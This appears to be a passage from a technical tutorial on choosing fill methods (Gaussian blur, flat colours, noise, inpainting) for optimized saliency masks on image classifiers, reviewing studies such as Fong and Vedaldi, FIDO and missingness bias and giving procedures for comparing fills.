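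As the blur widened, masks for the ordinary ResNet-50 tended to become noisier and more scattered, while masks for the robust one became smoother and more concentrated. A plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a wider blur both removes more of the object and increases the contrast between the original and the fill. Removing more of the object should help the search settle on the right region, but the added contrast gives the search more to build artifacts from. A robust network reacts less to faint patterns, so it would mostly show the benefit of removing more of the object.

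If that is right, a mask that breaks up into specks as the blur widens is a sign of artifacts, and widening the blur further will not fix it. Switching to a robust network would not solve the problem either, because the mask would then explain a different model. The robust ResNet-50 was also much less accurate on ImageNet, at 56 per cent against 76 for the standard network.

Bansal and colleagues compared the influence of different settings using the Insertion score, which measures how quickly the class probability rises as pixels are added to a blank image, starting with those the mask ranks highest. Changing the blur width made this score vary 16.6 times as much as changing the random seed did. They averaged the score over all the pictures before measuring how much it varied, and random differences between seeds largely cancel out in such an average. The result therefore shows that blur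 width shifts scores systematically across a dataset, but not that a single mask is 16.6 times as sensitive to the width as to the seed. A benchmark that compares two methods at different widths is partly comparing the widths.

The number of optimization steps had an even larger effect, causing 74 times as much variation as the seed. For the ordinary ResNet-50, masks could still be changing noticeably after the usual 300 steps. Anyone comparing blur widths should therefore use the same number of steps for each width, and ideally check that the mask has settled before attributing a change to the blur.

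### Newer models may need a wider blur

These experiments all used convolutional networks, and vision transformers seem to recognize more in a blurred picture. When *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* removed fine detail from ImageNet test pictures, the accuracy of ResNets fell sharply, while that of vision transformers fell much less. A blur width that erases the class for a ResNet-50 may therefore leave it recognizable to a transformer.

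In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) give an idea of what such a model uses once the detail is gone. They blurred the input of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained on captioned web images. One test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The wider the blur, the more often the model chose the shape over the texture. A blur of 2.5 pixels also brought the model's errors closer to those of people.

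The study was about similarity to human vision, so it supports a wider blur for masks only indirectly. The shape measure leaves out every picture for which the model chose neither the shape nor the texture, so it does not show how often the model still recognized anything. The test also used 16 broad categories such as "bird" and "car", which should be easier to recognize after blurring than ImageNet's individual species.

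Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained classifiers to recognize defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They tested each model's heatmaps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how fast the class probability fell. The heatmaps for a small vision transformer did much better than those for the other three models when the fill was zeros, but the order of the models reversed when the fill was a blur of width 3. Jia and colleagues suggest that the blurred neighbourhood may retain enough of the defect for the model to recognize it. Their maps measure 64 by 64 pixels, so a width of 3 is equivalent to 10.5 at 224 pixels, which is close to the 2017 setting. They did not optimize masks, but a deletion search relies on the same kind of replacement.

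No one seems to have run a width sweep like that of Bansal and colleagues for masks on vision transformers. The broad comparison by Picard and colleagues includes a transformer, but none of its eleven fills is a Gaussian blur. People have already moved to blurs of around 20 pixels, as in Facebook's released code and the method of Trędowicz and colleagues.

### Choosing a width for a particular picture

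A sensible starting width is 10 pixels for a convolutional network and 20 for a vision transformer at an input size of 224, scaled in proportion for other sizes. The transformer value is a judgement based on the indirect evidence above. To test the width, one can blur the whole picture, run the classifier, and record both the raw score and the probability of the class. If the classifier still detects the class, the next step is to double the width and repeat the test.

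It is hard to tell from the class probability or raw score alone whether a blur has removed the evidence for a class, because the probability can fall when another class's score rises, and a raw score has no natural zero. One solution is to blur about a hundred pictures that do not contain the object and record their scores for the same class. If the blurred robin photograph scores no higher for "robin" than most of these, the blur has removed about as much as it needs to. If it scores clearly higher, some evidence remains, even if "robin" is no longer the top answer.

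For a preservation mask, this test measures exactly the score the image gets when the mask preserves nothing. For a deletion mask, the test is only a guide, because the final image will have a blurred object in sharp surroundings. It helps to draw a rough box around the object, blur only the area inside it, and check the score again.

Software can silently apply a weaker blur than requested. Many blur functions take both a width and a kernel size, the number of pixels over which they average. With a width of 10 and a kernel of only 11 pixels, the function cuts off most of the bell curve, and the result is about as strong as a blur of width 3. The kernel should span at least six times the width, or about 61 pixels in this case.

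A width that passes the test should be checked further by making masks at that width, half of it and double it, with the same starting mask and number of steps. A region that appears in the same place in all three masks is unlikely to depend much on the choice of width. If a deletion mask contracts onto the object as the blur widens, or a preservation mask grows to include more of the object, the narrower blur probably didn't remove all the evidence. The caption should give the final width, the input size and the score of the fully blurred picture.

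Some pictures never pass the test. In a 224-pixel picture of a seashore, the blur needs a width of about 80 pixels to reduce the broadest bands to less than a tenth of their contrast. At that width, the blur averages over most of the picture, the result depends heavily on how the software fills in colours beyond the edge, and the fill is close to a single flat colour. A wider blur may also make the masked image less natural, so at this point it makes more sense to choose a different fill than to widen the blur further.

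## Choosing a flat colour or noise

A flat colour or replacement noise keeps nothing of the pixels it covers, so it doesn't leave a smudge in the object's colours, as blurring a robin does. But it adds content of its own, such as Dabkowski and Gal's example of a green patch that could look like grass and so suggest a giraffe. They argue that every way of removing part of a picture adds some evidence, even cropping.

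How a classifier responds to a fill colour depends on the images it was trained on. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a black patch could resemble floodwater to a flood detector. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares fills for flood detection, repeats advice from the earth sciences to choose a fill that suits the purpose of the explanation. Jia and colleagues filled their semiconductor maps with zeros because zero is the background value there. That is a better reason than most, but zeros in the middle of a wafer still create a hole that a real wafer is unlikely to have.

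Picard and colleagues tested eight fills by giving ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, pictures made entirely of one fill. For most of the fills, the network confidently predicted particular classes, although an empty picture should give every class nearly the same score. The network processes a black or grey area as part of the picture, even though people see it as covering something.

### Edges around the fill

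A fill also creates edges. For a blend of picture and fill, the product rule splits the local slope of the masked image into three parts:

∇Φ = m · ∇x + (1 − m) · ∇r + (x − r) · ∇m

The changes between neighbouring pixels in a masked image have three parts. The first is what remains of the picture's own edges, the second is the texture of the fill, and the third is new edges that neither image contains. With a flat colour the second part is zero, but the third can be large. If the fill differs from the sky in a picture by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a mask that drops from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels creates a step of 0.6. Spreading the drop over 20 pixels reduces the step to 0.03 per pixel.

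Smoothing the mask makes the border of a noise fill more gradual but does not remove the grain inside it. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.2, neighbouring pixels inside the filled region still typically differ by about 0.28. In a smooth area such as sky, a blurred copy of the image adds neither grain nor a visible border.

Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failed mask, which marked the sky but not the pole, to sharp contrasts of this kind. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) use this picture in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* to warn that a mask may lower the score without covering the important pixels. The failed mask used the same area and smoothness penalties as Fong and Vedaldi's standard blur masks, so penalties that work for blur may be too weak for a flat colour.

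Another of their failed masks had elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. It used constant, noise and blur fills jointly, so the example cannot show which fill caused them. Both penalties were ten times weaker than standard, at 10⁻⁵ for area and 10⁻³ for smoothness.

A flat fill is riskiest when the mask can vary freely from pixel to pixel. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask with a fill of zero that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognizing the cat. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured how much smoothness helps. Their hallucination score is the number of edges in the masked picture that are absent from the original, divided by the number of edges in the original.

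In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-18, masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high scores, and one of them created an artificial barn. The very smooth masks of the 2019 method scored close to zero. The score counts edges but doesn't test whether they affect the classifier. The study did not compare fills, but it suggests that a rough mask causes more false edges than a flat fill does. Smoothing the mask doesn't change the colour of the patch, so a grey blob with a soft border can still add evidence.

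### Classes that grey patches suggest

Agarwal and Nguyen used LIME to examine what a ResNet-50 predicts for partly greyed pictures. LIME cuts a picture into irregular segments, greys out random sets of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. They made 500 greyed versions of each of 200 pictures. The network assigned about 20.5 per cent of these 100,000 images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the predictions were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, those three would receive 0.3 per cent. When an inpainter filled the segments instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly, so the choice of photographs does not explain the result.

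Scattered grey segments look rather like puzzle pieces, while an optimized mask usually covers one or two compact areas, so the 20.5 per cent probably overstates the problem for smooth masks. In a second test, closer to the shape of these masks, Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey square of 53 × 53 pixels, about 6 per cent of the picture, across 1,000 photographs. When the square lay outside the box around the object, it changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square.

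Some of that gap may reflect real evidence, because the surroundings can support a class and an inpainter partly restores them. But an effect of this size could shift a mask away from an object whose parts each contribute little. Using the raw class score removes the influence of other classes such as "jigsaw puzzle", but the patch can still change the robin score directly.

### Missingness bias

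Jain and colleagues call this kind of distortion missingness bias. They compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, after training both on ImageNet with the same simple data augmentation. They divided each of 10,000 test images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, then blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. They removed patches at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient.

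When half the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread over the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the black patches themselves caused the change. With a quarter of the image black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. The transformer's new predictions were usually still related to its original ones.

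Replacing black with the average ImageNet colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks, including an adversarially trained one, and with irregular segments instead of squares. It was weaker for very large patches, which is mildly encouraging for compact masks.

Blur reduced the bias without removing it. But Jain and colleagues combined a width of 10 with a kernel of only 21 pixels, so their blur was about as strong as one of width 5 or 6. Part of the improvement probably came from image content that the blur left visible, and they could still roughly identify many of the fully blurred pictures themselves.

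One of their tests resembles removing a single object. They covered the people in 21,634 photographs from MS-COCO, where each picture has labels for several objects, and checked whether the predictions for the other objects changed. Those predictions were less stable for the ResNet with black patches than for the transformer with dropped tokens.

The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out pixels for the transformer. The transformer was still much less biased than the ResNet, though dropping tokens worked better than blacking out pixels. A flat fill may therefore do less harm on a vision transformer than on a ResNet, at least on ImageNet.

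Medical pictures show the limits of that advantage. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that black patches pushed a transformer for brain scans towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. Filling with the average colour gave inconsistent results across their tasks. They propose a cheap correction to the network's raw scores z:

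corrected scores = W · z + b

Sridhar and colleagues fit the correction's parameters, W and b, so that the prediction for a picture with missing patches matches the prediction for the intact picture. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or masking its attention to the missing patches. A mask search could include the correction, but the fitting also pushes the prediction towards the original answer when the missing patches contained the tumour, so it might hide part of the drop that a deletion mask is meant to find. With 1,000 classes, W would have a million entries, and they warn that a correction with so many parameters can overfit.

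### How the bias affects explanations

Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For the ResNet, the most important patches under one colour matched those under another hardly more than random selections would. For the transformer, the explanations were identical only because patches were removed by dropping their tokens, which involves no fill colour.

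They then removed the patches that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. The ResNet's own explanations did no better than random ones or ones made for a different network, while the transformer's own explanations clearly did best. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half their patches blacked out made its own explanations outperform the others again, but they then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

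The same test included masks optimized by a version of the 2017 method, with one value per patch and a black fill. On the ResNet-50, these also did no better than random. This is a serious warning about black fills, but it does not prove that the masks were meaningless, because the test itself blacks out patches and the bias could hide the difference between a good mask and a random one.

### What token dropping would require of a mask

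Jain and colleagues remove tokens after the transformer has labelled each one with its position, so the rest keep their original positions. If a region covers only part of a patch, they drop the whole token. The mask value for each patch must therefore be exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values in between.

One way round this is to search without gradients. A greedy search tries removing each patch in turn, keeps the best removal and repeats. Removing 20 patches from a picture of 196 takes 3,730 runs of the network, compared with 300 forward and backward runs for a standard mask. The greedy search can also miss pairs of patches that matter only together, such as two patches that each show a seal.

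Another option is to fade a token's influence within the network. In attention, each token i gathers information from the others according to match scores s_ij. Multiplying each token's share by its mask value gives:

share of token j = m_j · exp(s_ij) / Σ_k m_k · exp(s_ik)

At m_j = 1 nothing changes, and at m_j = 0 the other tokens receive nothing from token j, as if it were absent. The formula must apply in every attention layer, and the special token that collects the class information keeps a value of 1. This is a possible construction that Jain and colleagues did not test. Intermediate values would also produce attention patterns that the network did not encounter in training, so the final mask should be rounded to 0 and 1 and checked again with the tokens at 0 removed.

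### One noise sample or a fresh one at each step

As the three-pixel example showed, a single noise sample kept throughout the search can make a pixel look important by chance. The effect grows with the number of pixels the mask can select separately.

A linear example shows the rough size of this effect. A grey area has 1,024 pixels, all equal to the mean of the noise. Each pixel has a random weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Replacing the whole area with noise does not change the score on average. But a mask that replaces only the pixels where the noise lowers the score, about half of them, reduces it by about 0.82. If each mask value controls a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the possible drop is only about 0.10, because the effects of pixels within a block largely cancel out.

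Drawing new noise at each step removes this gain, since a pixel that helps in one draw is as likely to hurt in the next. Kolek and colleagues write the preservation objective in this form, with the fill r as a random draw:

maximize over m:  E_r[ P_c(m · x + (1 − m) · r) ] − λ · Σ_u m(u)

Each step then estimates the average E_r from one or more draws. Using four draws instead of one halves the random error in the gradient but takes four times as many runs. Every draw has the same grainy texture, so even with fresh noise, a mask can lower the score by adding a grainy patch.

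A simple way to check a mask made with fixed noise is to apply it with 20 new noise samples. If most of the drop in score disappears, the mask depended on the original sample. The scale of the noise also matters. One of Picard and colleagues' fills has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the noise values fall outside that range.

### Mixing fills at random

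Dabkowski and Gal vary the type of fill. When their method builds a masked image, it uses a blurred copy with σ = 10 half of the time and a random colour with added Gaussian noise otherwise. They used this mix to train a separate network that predicts masks in a single pass, so that the network could not adapt to one way of removing evidence. They report that the mix greatly improved the masks.

The same mix could be used in a search for a single mask, though their result does not show how well it would work there. An artifact would have to lower the score under blur as well as under many colours, which should be harder. However, the mask would no longer be based on a single definition of absence. A region that matters only when a flat colour replaces it counts for half as much, and a weak blur can still leave the class recognizable in the blurred half of the images.

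Random colours also do not fully solve the problem of pixels that match the fill. As with noise, they affect a linear classifier on average as their average colour would, so a mid-grey pixel still gets no weight if the colours average to mid-grey. Separate masks for black and white fills would reveal such a pixel.

### Choosing between them

The costs below assume 300 steps, with one run meaning a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

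| Fill | Runs | What it offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 300 | Repeatable, with moderate contrast in most pictures | Cannot mark pixels that match it |
| Three colours, one mask each | 900 | Shows which regions depend on the colour | Bias common to all flat patches |
| Fresh noise, one draw per step | 300 | No dependence on a single sample | Grainy texture and an unsteady gradient |
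| Fresh noise, four draws per step | 1,200 | A steadier gradient | Grainy texture |
| Random mix of blur and colours | 300 or more | Makes artifacts specific to one fill less likely | Blends several definitions of absence |

"Average colour" can refer to the average of the whole dataset, one picture or one patch. A more local average blends in better but preserves more of the original. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each 16 × 16 patch with its own average colour in a demonstration on a vision transformer, so a fully replaced picture is a pixelated version of the original. Averaging over 16 pixels smooths about as much as a Gaussian blur of width 4.6, which leaves a lot of coarse evidence. The dataset average is therefore safer for removing a class.

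The exact colour may matter little for average results. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested five flat baselines for integrated gradients on two networks. Its deletion scores ranged only from 0.5368 to 0.5381 on EVA-02, a recent vision transformer, and from 0.3254 to 0.3276 on ResNet101. Explanations of individual pictures can still differ greatly between colours, as they did with Jain and colleagues' eight colours, so a second colour is still worth testing.

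When blur cannot erase the evidence for a class, as with a seashore, it is reasonable to start with the dataset's average colour, a smooth mask and the raw class score. Before optimizing the mask, one can place a patch of that colour at several spots away from the object and record how much the score changes. If the changes are large, another colour may work better. A second mask, optimized with a strongly contrasting colour, can then show whether the first missed any regions that matched its fill colour. Fresh noise is worth the extra runs mainly when every flat colour strongly suggests some class.

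## Comparing the masks that different fills produce

A fair comparison of fills uses the same classifier, pictures and search, and changes only what replaces the removed pixels. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) came closest to this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, where they used each of six fills to make masks for a ResNet classifier on 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Their method, FIDO, is named after dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

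### A search over random binary masks

FIDO assigns each pixel u a probability θ(u) of staying in the picture and draws random masks from these probabilities. In each sampled mask z, a pixel is either 1 and stays or 0 and takes the fill r, so no pixel is ever a mixture. The preservation objective becomes:

minimize over θ:  E_z[ λ · Σ_u z(u) − s_c(z · x + (1 − z) · r) ]

E_z is the average over sampled masks. The penalty appears in the paper as λ · Σ_u (1 − z(u)), which is almost certainly a mistake, because the search could then keep the whole picture without any penalty. The score s_c is the log-odds, log(P_c / (1 − P_c)). Like the softmax probability, it falls when another class gains.

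All probabilities start at 0.5. Since a mask value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, the search uses a smooth approximation with values close to 0 or 1. After 300 batches of sampled masks, the probabilities are the saliency map. Chang and colleagues got poor results with fewer than four masks per batch, so one map takes at least 1,200 runs of the classifier, compared with 300 for the 2017 method.

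Three of the fills are simple: the average training colour, a blur of width 10, and a random colour with Gaussian noise. The other three use the kept pixels. One averages them in a 15 × 15 window, one is an autoencoder trained to complete pictures, and one is an inpainting network called Contextual Attention.

### Two measures that reward different masks

Lower values are better on both measures in the table. The last two rows show what a fixed box scores without any mask.

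| Fill or box | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Inpainting network | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Central box, half the picture | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Whole picture | 59.7% | 1.029 |

Localization error compares the mask with boxes that people drew around the objects. Chang and colleagues drew the smallest box that contained all pixels with a probability above 0.5. The box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box is more than 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

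The saliency metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, cuts out the same box, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it:

saliency metric = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the box's share of the picture and p is the probability of the class in the enlarged crop. The metric rewards small boxes in which the classifier still recognizes the class. It uses no fill, so it doesn't directly favour masks made with a particular fill.

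The inpainting network has the best saliency metric and the worst localization error of the six fills. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a robin covers 40 per cent of the picture, and the mask marks only the head, whose box covers 5 per cent. The IoU is 0.125, so the mask fails on localization. But if the classifier gives the enlarged head a probability of 0.8, the saliency metric is −2.77, far better than the −0.81 for a box around the whole bird with a probability of 0.9. Chang and colleagues did not expect their masks to match the hand-drawn boxes, which are typically large. On 1,971 pictures, the inpainter's masks also had the smallest share of their area outside the object's box, so its localization errors probably come from boxes that are too small rather than misplaced.

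The simple fills probably err in the other direction. A single stray pixel in a corner can stretch the box across the picture. The results for the mean colour, blur and random fills are also closer to the whole-picture results than those for the local average are.

Neither measure is hard to do well on, because the central box beats five of the six fills on each. The differences between the simple fills are small. Chance would move an error rate on 50,000 pictures by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the 2.3-point difference between mean colour and random is real, but it could reflect the size of the masks. Chang and colleagues compared the fills at the same λ, and a fill that changes the score more can shift the balance between score and area. Fixing the area in advance, as Fong and colleagues did in 2019, would remove this problem.

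### The search method affects the comparison

Chang and colleagues also tested a continuous mask like the 2017 one on 1,000 pictures. An inpainter requires each pixel to be either kept or missing, so they converted the mask to a binary one at one of eight thresholds before filling in the missing pixels. The table gives the best result for each measure.

| Search | Fill | Localization error | Saliency metric |
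|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous mask | Blur | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Continuous mask | Random | 55.0% | 0.912 |
| Continuous mask | Inpainting network | 57.5% | 0.535 |
| Sampled binary masks | Blur | 48.7% | 0.763 |
| Sampled binary masks | Random | 53.3% | 0.784 |
| Sampled binary masks | Inpainting network | 52.1% | −0.092 |

With a continuous mask, the random fill gives a lower localization error than blur. Switching to sampled masks lowers the error by 12.6 points for blur but only 1.7 for random, which puts blur ahead. A comparison of fills under one search method may therefore not hold under another.

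The reversal is less certain. In the larger test, sampled masks had a slightly lower error rate with the random fill (50.8 per cent) than with blur (51.6 per cent). An error rate on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The inpainter's error differs by 4.9 points between the two tests, about three standard errors, so their settings may have differed too. The inpainter leads on the saliency metric in both tests.

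The λ used for the continuous masks may also have been too low. Chang and colleagues found that the search for continuous masks needs a λ about five times as high as the other search to give masks that look comparable, yet they used the same λ for both in another test. If they did so here, the continuous masks were too large. With blur, the continuous masks did about as badly as the whole picture in the larger test.

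An inpainter does not fix a continuous mask by itself. Depending on the threshold, its localization error ranged from 57.5 to 90.2 per cent.

The objective can also affect the masks. Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts with deletion than with preservation, especially with the mean colour. They suspect that deletion is too easy, since a mask can succeed by raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes. Fong and Vedaldi preferred deletion in their supplementary materials, where they used blur. They argue that a picture always contains some evidence to delete, while raising a low score may require artifacts. Both judgements rest on looking at example masks. A comparison of fills should use the same objective throughout, so that differences between objectives aren't mistaken for differences between fills.

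### Patches, lines and scattered pixels

Different fills also seem to produce different artifacts. With the continuous search, Chang and colleagues saw small patches and isolated pixels under the blur fill, and lines away from the object under the random fill. All the methods produced artifacts when the area penalty was low.

The difference between pixel and fill may explain this, although they did not test it. In a preservation search, the fill covers most of the picture. Keeping a thin strip of smooth sky therefore creates a visible line when the fill is noise, but changes almost nothing when the fill is blur. With blur, artifacts should instead appear as spots in places with fine detail.

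Another test measured how much each fill disturbs the classifier when most of the evidence remains. Chang and colleagues replaced randomly scattered pixels in 1,000 pictures, which should leave the object recognizable, and recorded the probability of the correct class. That probability stayed much higher with the autoencoder and the inpainting network than with the simple fills. Replacing one pixel of a robin's breast with the mean colour removes little information, but replacing thousands creates a speckled texture.

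FIDO's first masks, as the paper describes them, keep or replace each pixel almost independently, so the classifier starts with speckled pictures. This puts the simple fills (mean colour, blur and noise) at a disadvantage they would not have with a smooth mask. FIDO's results therefore probably exaggerate how badly these fills would do with the smooth masks of 2017 and 2019.

### Applying a mask with a different fill

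If a mask depends on quirks of one fill, it should stop working with another. Fong and Vedaldi tested this with masks made using blur. They smoothed each mask further, converted it to binary masks at thresholds from 0 to 0.95, and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet images with constant, noise and blur fills. As the threshold rose, GoogLeNet's class probability fell quickly with all three fills.

The effect was not specific to blur, and it could not have depended on fine patterns, because the smoothing removed them. But a higher threshold replaces more of the picture, and any large enough hole lowers the score. The test had no control with holes of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. It also did not try the reverse, applying blur through masks made with a constant colour or noise, which would be a harder test because blur adds the least new structure.

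Trędowicz and colleagues ran a newer test on two vision transformers. They made preservation masks with their mixture of blur and a distorted copy, kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, and filled the rest by interpolating between pixels and adding noise. The average class probability was 74 per cent on ViT-B/16 and 76 per cent on DeiT-III-B/16. When the top 10 per cent came from the 2019 method, it was 24 and 26 per cent. The size of the kept region cannot explain this difference, so the masks must have contained evidence that the models could still use after the fill changed.

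### Blurred discs against grey squares

Fong and Vedaldi also compared fills without optimizing a mask. They slid a small patch across about 20,000 pictures from the COCO dataset and checked whether the position with the largest effect was on the object. It was 45.4 per cent of the time with blurred discs and 44.5 per cent with squares of the mean colour.

The comparison changes several things at once. A disc 35 pixels across covers 21 per cent less area than a 35-pixel square, and the discs had soft edges while the squares had hard ones. Fong and Vedaldi expected the discs to do better because both the blur and the soft edges should cause fewer artifacts, but the result cannot separate the two effects because both changed together. The supplement gives the distance between positions as 8 pixels in one place and 28 in another. The 28 is probably a mistake, since a 28 × 28 grid of positions,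 which the supplement also mentions, would mean 8 pixels in a 224-pixel picture.

The difference of 0.9 points would be weak evidence for blur even without these problems. The choice of search had a much larger effect, as optimized masks with the same blur width found the object only 37.5 per cent of the time. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the optimized masks often missed very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties on area and roughness. Optimized masks also tend to have many pixels tied for the highest value, and the test averaged their positions, which can give a point between two objects.

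### Results from other methods

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found less benefit from inpainting. They trained a separate network to predict masks for a ResNet-50, with the classifier fixed or with a changing pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked pictures. They tested Contextual Attention and DFNet, an inpainter trained on irregular holes. Lower values are again better.

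| Fill | Fixed: localization error | Fixed: saliency metric | Pool: localization error | Pool: saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36.1% | 0.04 | 33.2% | 0.11 |
| Blur | 36.2% | 0.08 | 34.2% | 0.08 |
| Contextual Attention | 39.4% | 0.11 | 33.6% | 0.12 |
| DFNet | 39.6% | −0.03 | 38.7% | 0.01 |

DFNet repeats the pattern seen with FIDO's inpainter, with a better saliency metric but worse localization than the simple fills. Contextual Attention, the inpainter that FIDO used, does not repeat it. Its public version was trained only on rectangular holes, which may explain part of the difference. Adding binary masks to it raised the localization error further, to 42.9 per cent with the fixed classifier.

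Phang and colleagues draw the box around the largest connected part of the mask, which may also help the simple fills because a stray pixel in a corner does not affect the box. They also tuned the penalties with the zero fill and did not retune them for the other fills, which could make the inpainters look worse than they are.

Saliency metric scores are not comparable between the two papers. The whole picture scores 0.44 here and 1.029 in Chang and colleagues' test. A central box covering half the picture scores −0.09 here, better than every mask in the table, so even a good score may be weak evidence about the fill.

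More recently, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compared twelve fills on two networks, using each fill as the starting point of a path that gradually changes into the original picture. The table shows six that illustrate the pattern. It gives the overlap (IoU) between each resulting map and the outline of the object, where higher is better.

| Fill | EVA-02 (transformer) | ResNet101 (convolutional) |
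|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Blur | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.052 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled blocks | 0.027 | 0.137 |

On ResNet101, uniform noise gave the best overlap of all twelve fills. On EVA-02, it gave 31 per cent less overlap than a zero fill, and Gaussian noise gave three quarters less. A ranking of fills from one network may therefore be wrong for another, and this includes FIDO's ranking, which came from a 2018 ResNet.

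The close agreement between the five flat colours in this test may not carry over to masks. At each step of the path, the method gives pixel i this share of the change in score, where g_i is the gradient and τ is a constant:

share of pixel i = exp(g_i² / τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j² / τ)

The fill affects the map only through the images along the path and the classifier's response to them, because the formula does not include the difference between pixel and fill, x − r. An optimized mask also depends directly on x − r, so the choice of flat colour could affect it more.

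### A procedure for comparing fills

To compare fills on one picture, it helps to choose fills that differ in kind, such as a blur that passes the width test, the average colour and fresh noise. The classifier, score, objective, smoothing and number of steps should stay the same, and the mask area should be fixed at 5 or 10 per cent. Making three masks per fill from different random starts shows how much masks vary when the fill does not change. With 300 steps per mask and one noise sample per step, the nine masks take 2,700 runs of the classifier.

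The next step is to measure the overlap between masks using IoU. Two unrelated masks that each cover a share a of the picture overlap by chance by about a / (2 − a), or 0.05 for masks of 10 per cent. Real masks tend to cluster near the centre, so masks from different pictures give a better estimate of this floor. The results can then go on a common scale:

relative agreement = (overlap across fills − floor) / (overlap across starts − floor)

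A value near 1 means that changing the fill alters the mask no more than changing the starting point does, while a value near 0 means that masks from different fills are no more alike than masks of unrelated pictures. For example, if the overlap is 0.35 across fills, 0.60 across starting points and 0.08 across unrelated pictures, the value is (0.35 − 0.08) / (0.60 − 0.08), or about 0.52.

Results from Trędowicz and colleagues give a sense of realistic values. With a class probability as the target, masks for the same network from different random seeds had an IoU of about 0.6, so masks from two fills would not reach 1 even if the fills were equivalent. Masks for a small vision transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by 0.13. In a separate control, masks for a trained network and one with random weights overlapped by 0.04. The correlation between mask values was 0.27 across the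 two trained networks and 0.28 in the control, so a correlation of that size should not count as agreement.

The last step is to apply each mask with every fill and record the drop in the raw class score. The control is a copy of one mask, moved away from the object. The numbers below for the robin photograph are invented.

| Mask | Applied with blur | Applied with grey | Applied with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
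| Made with blur | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Made with grey | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Made with noise | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Blur mask, moved off the bird | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The blur and grey masks work with all three fills and do much better than the moved mask. The noise mask works well only with noise, so it is probably an artifact. Noise also lowers the score by 4.8 when it does not cover the bird, so a large drop with noise is a poor guide to where the evidence is.

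Optimizing one mask for several fills at once takes less computation than optimizing a separate mask for each. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) averages the objective over a set of fills, partly because any single fill may match some of the pixels. The resulting mask depends less on any one fill, but it doesn't show where different fills would produce different masks.

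### What agreement and disagreement mean

When different fills produce similar masks, the masks are less likely to depend on the colour, grain or edges of any one fill. This evidence is stronger when the fills have little in common. Black, average-colour and random-colour patches all pushed Jain and colleagues' ResNet towards unrelated classes, so masks made with these three fills could agree because the fills share a bias. Masks can also agree because they all started from the same central disc.

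*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* shows how agreement between maps can mislead. The study slid patches with five different fills over radar images to find out what a flood detector relies on. Three of the fills gave similar maps: the average land colour, a colour drawn from the surroundings, and a patch from another image. Most of the dataset shows land, so these three usually put something like land in the gap, which made them nearly the same fill.

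For some groups of images, all three maps ranked land above water in importance for detecting the flood. But when the study replaced regions starting with the highest-ranked, the detected flood area changed little until the replacement reached the water, so all three maps had ranked the main evidence too low. This test was not neutral, because it also used a fill, replacing land with the average water colour and water with the average land colour. But it revealed an error that comparing the three maps could not.

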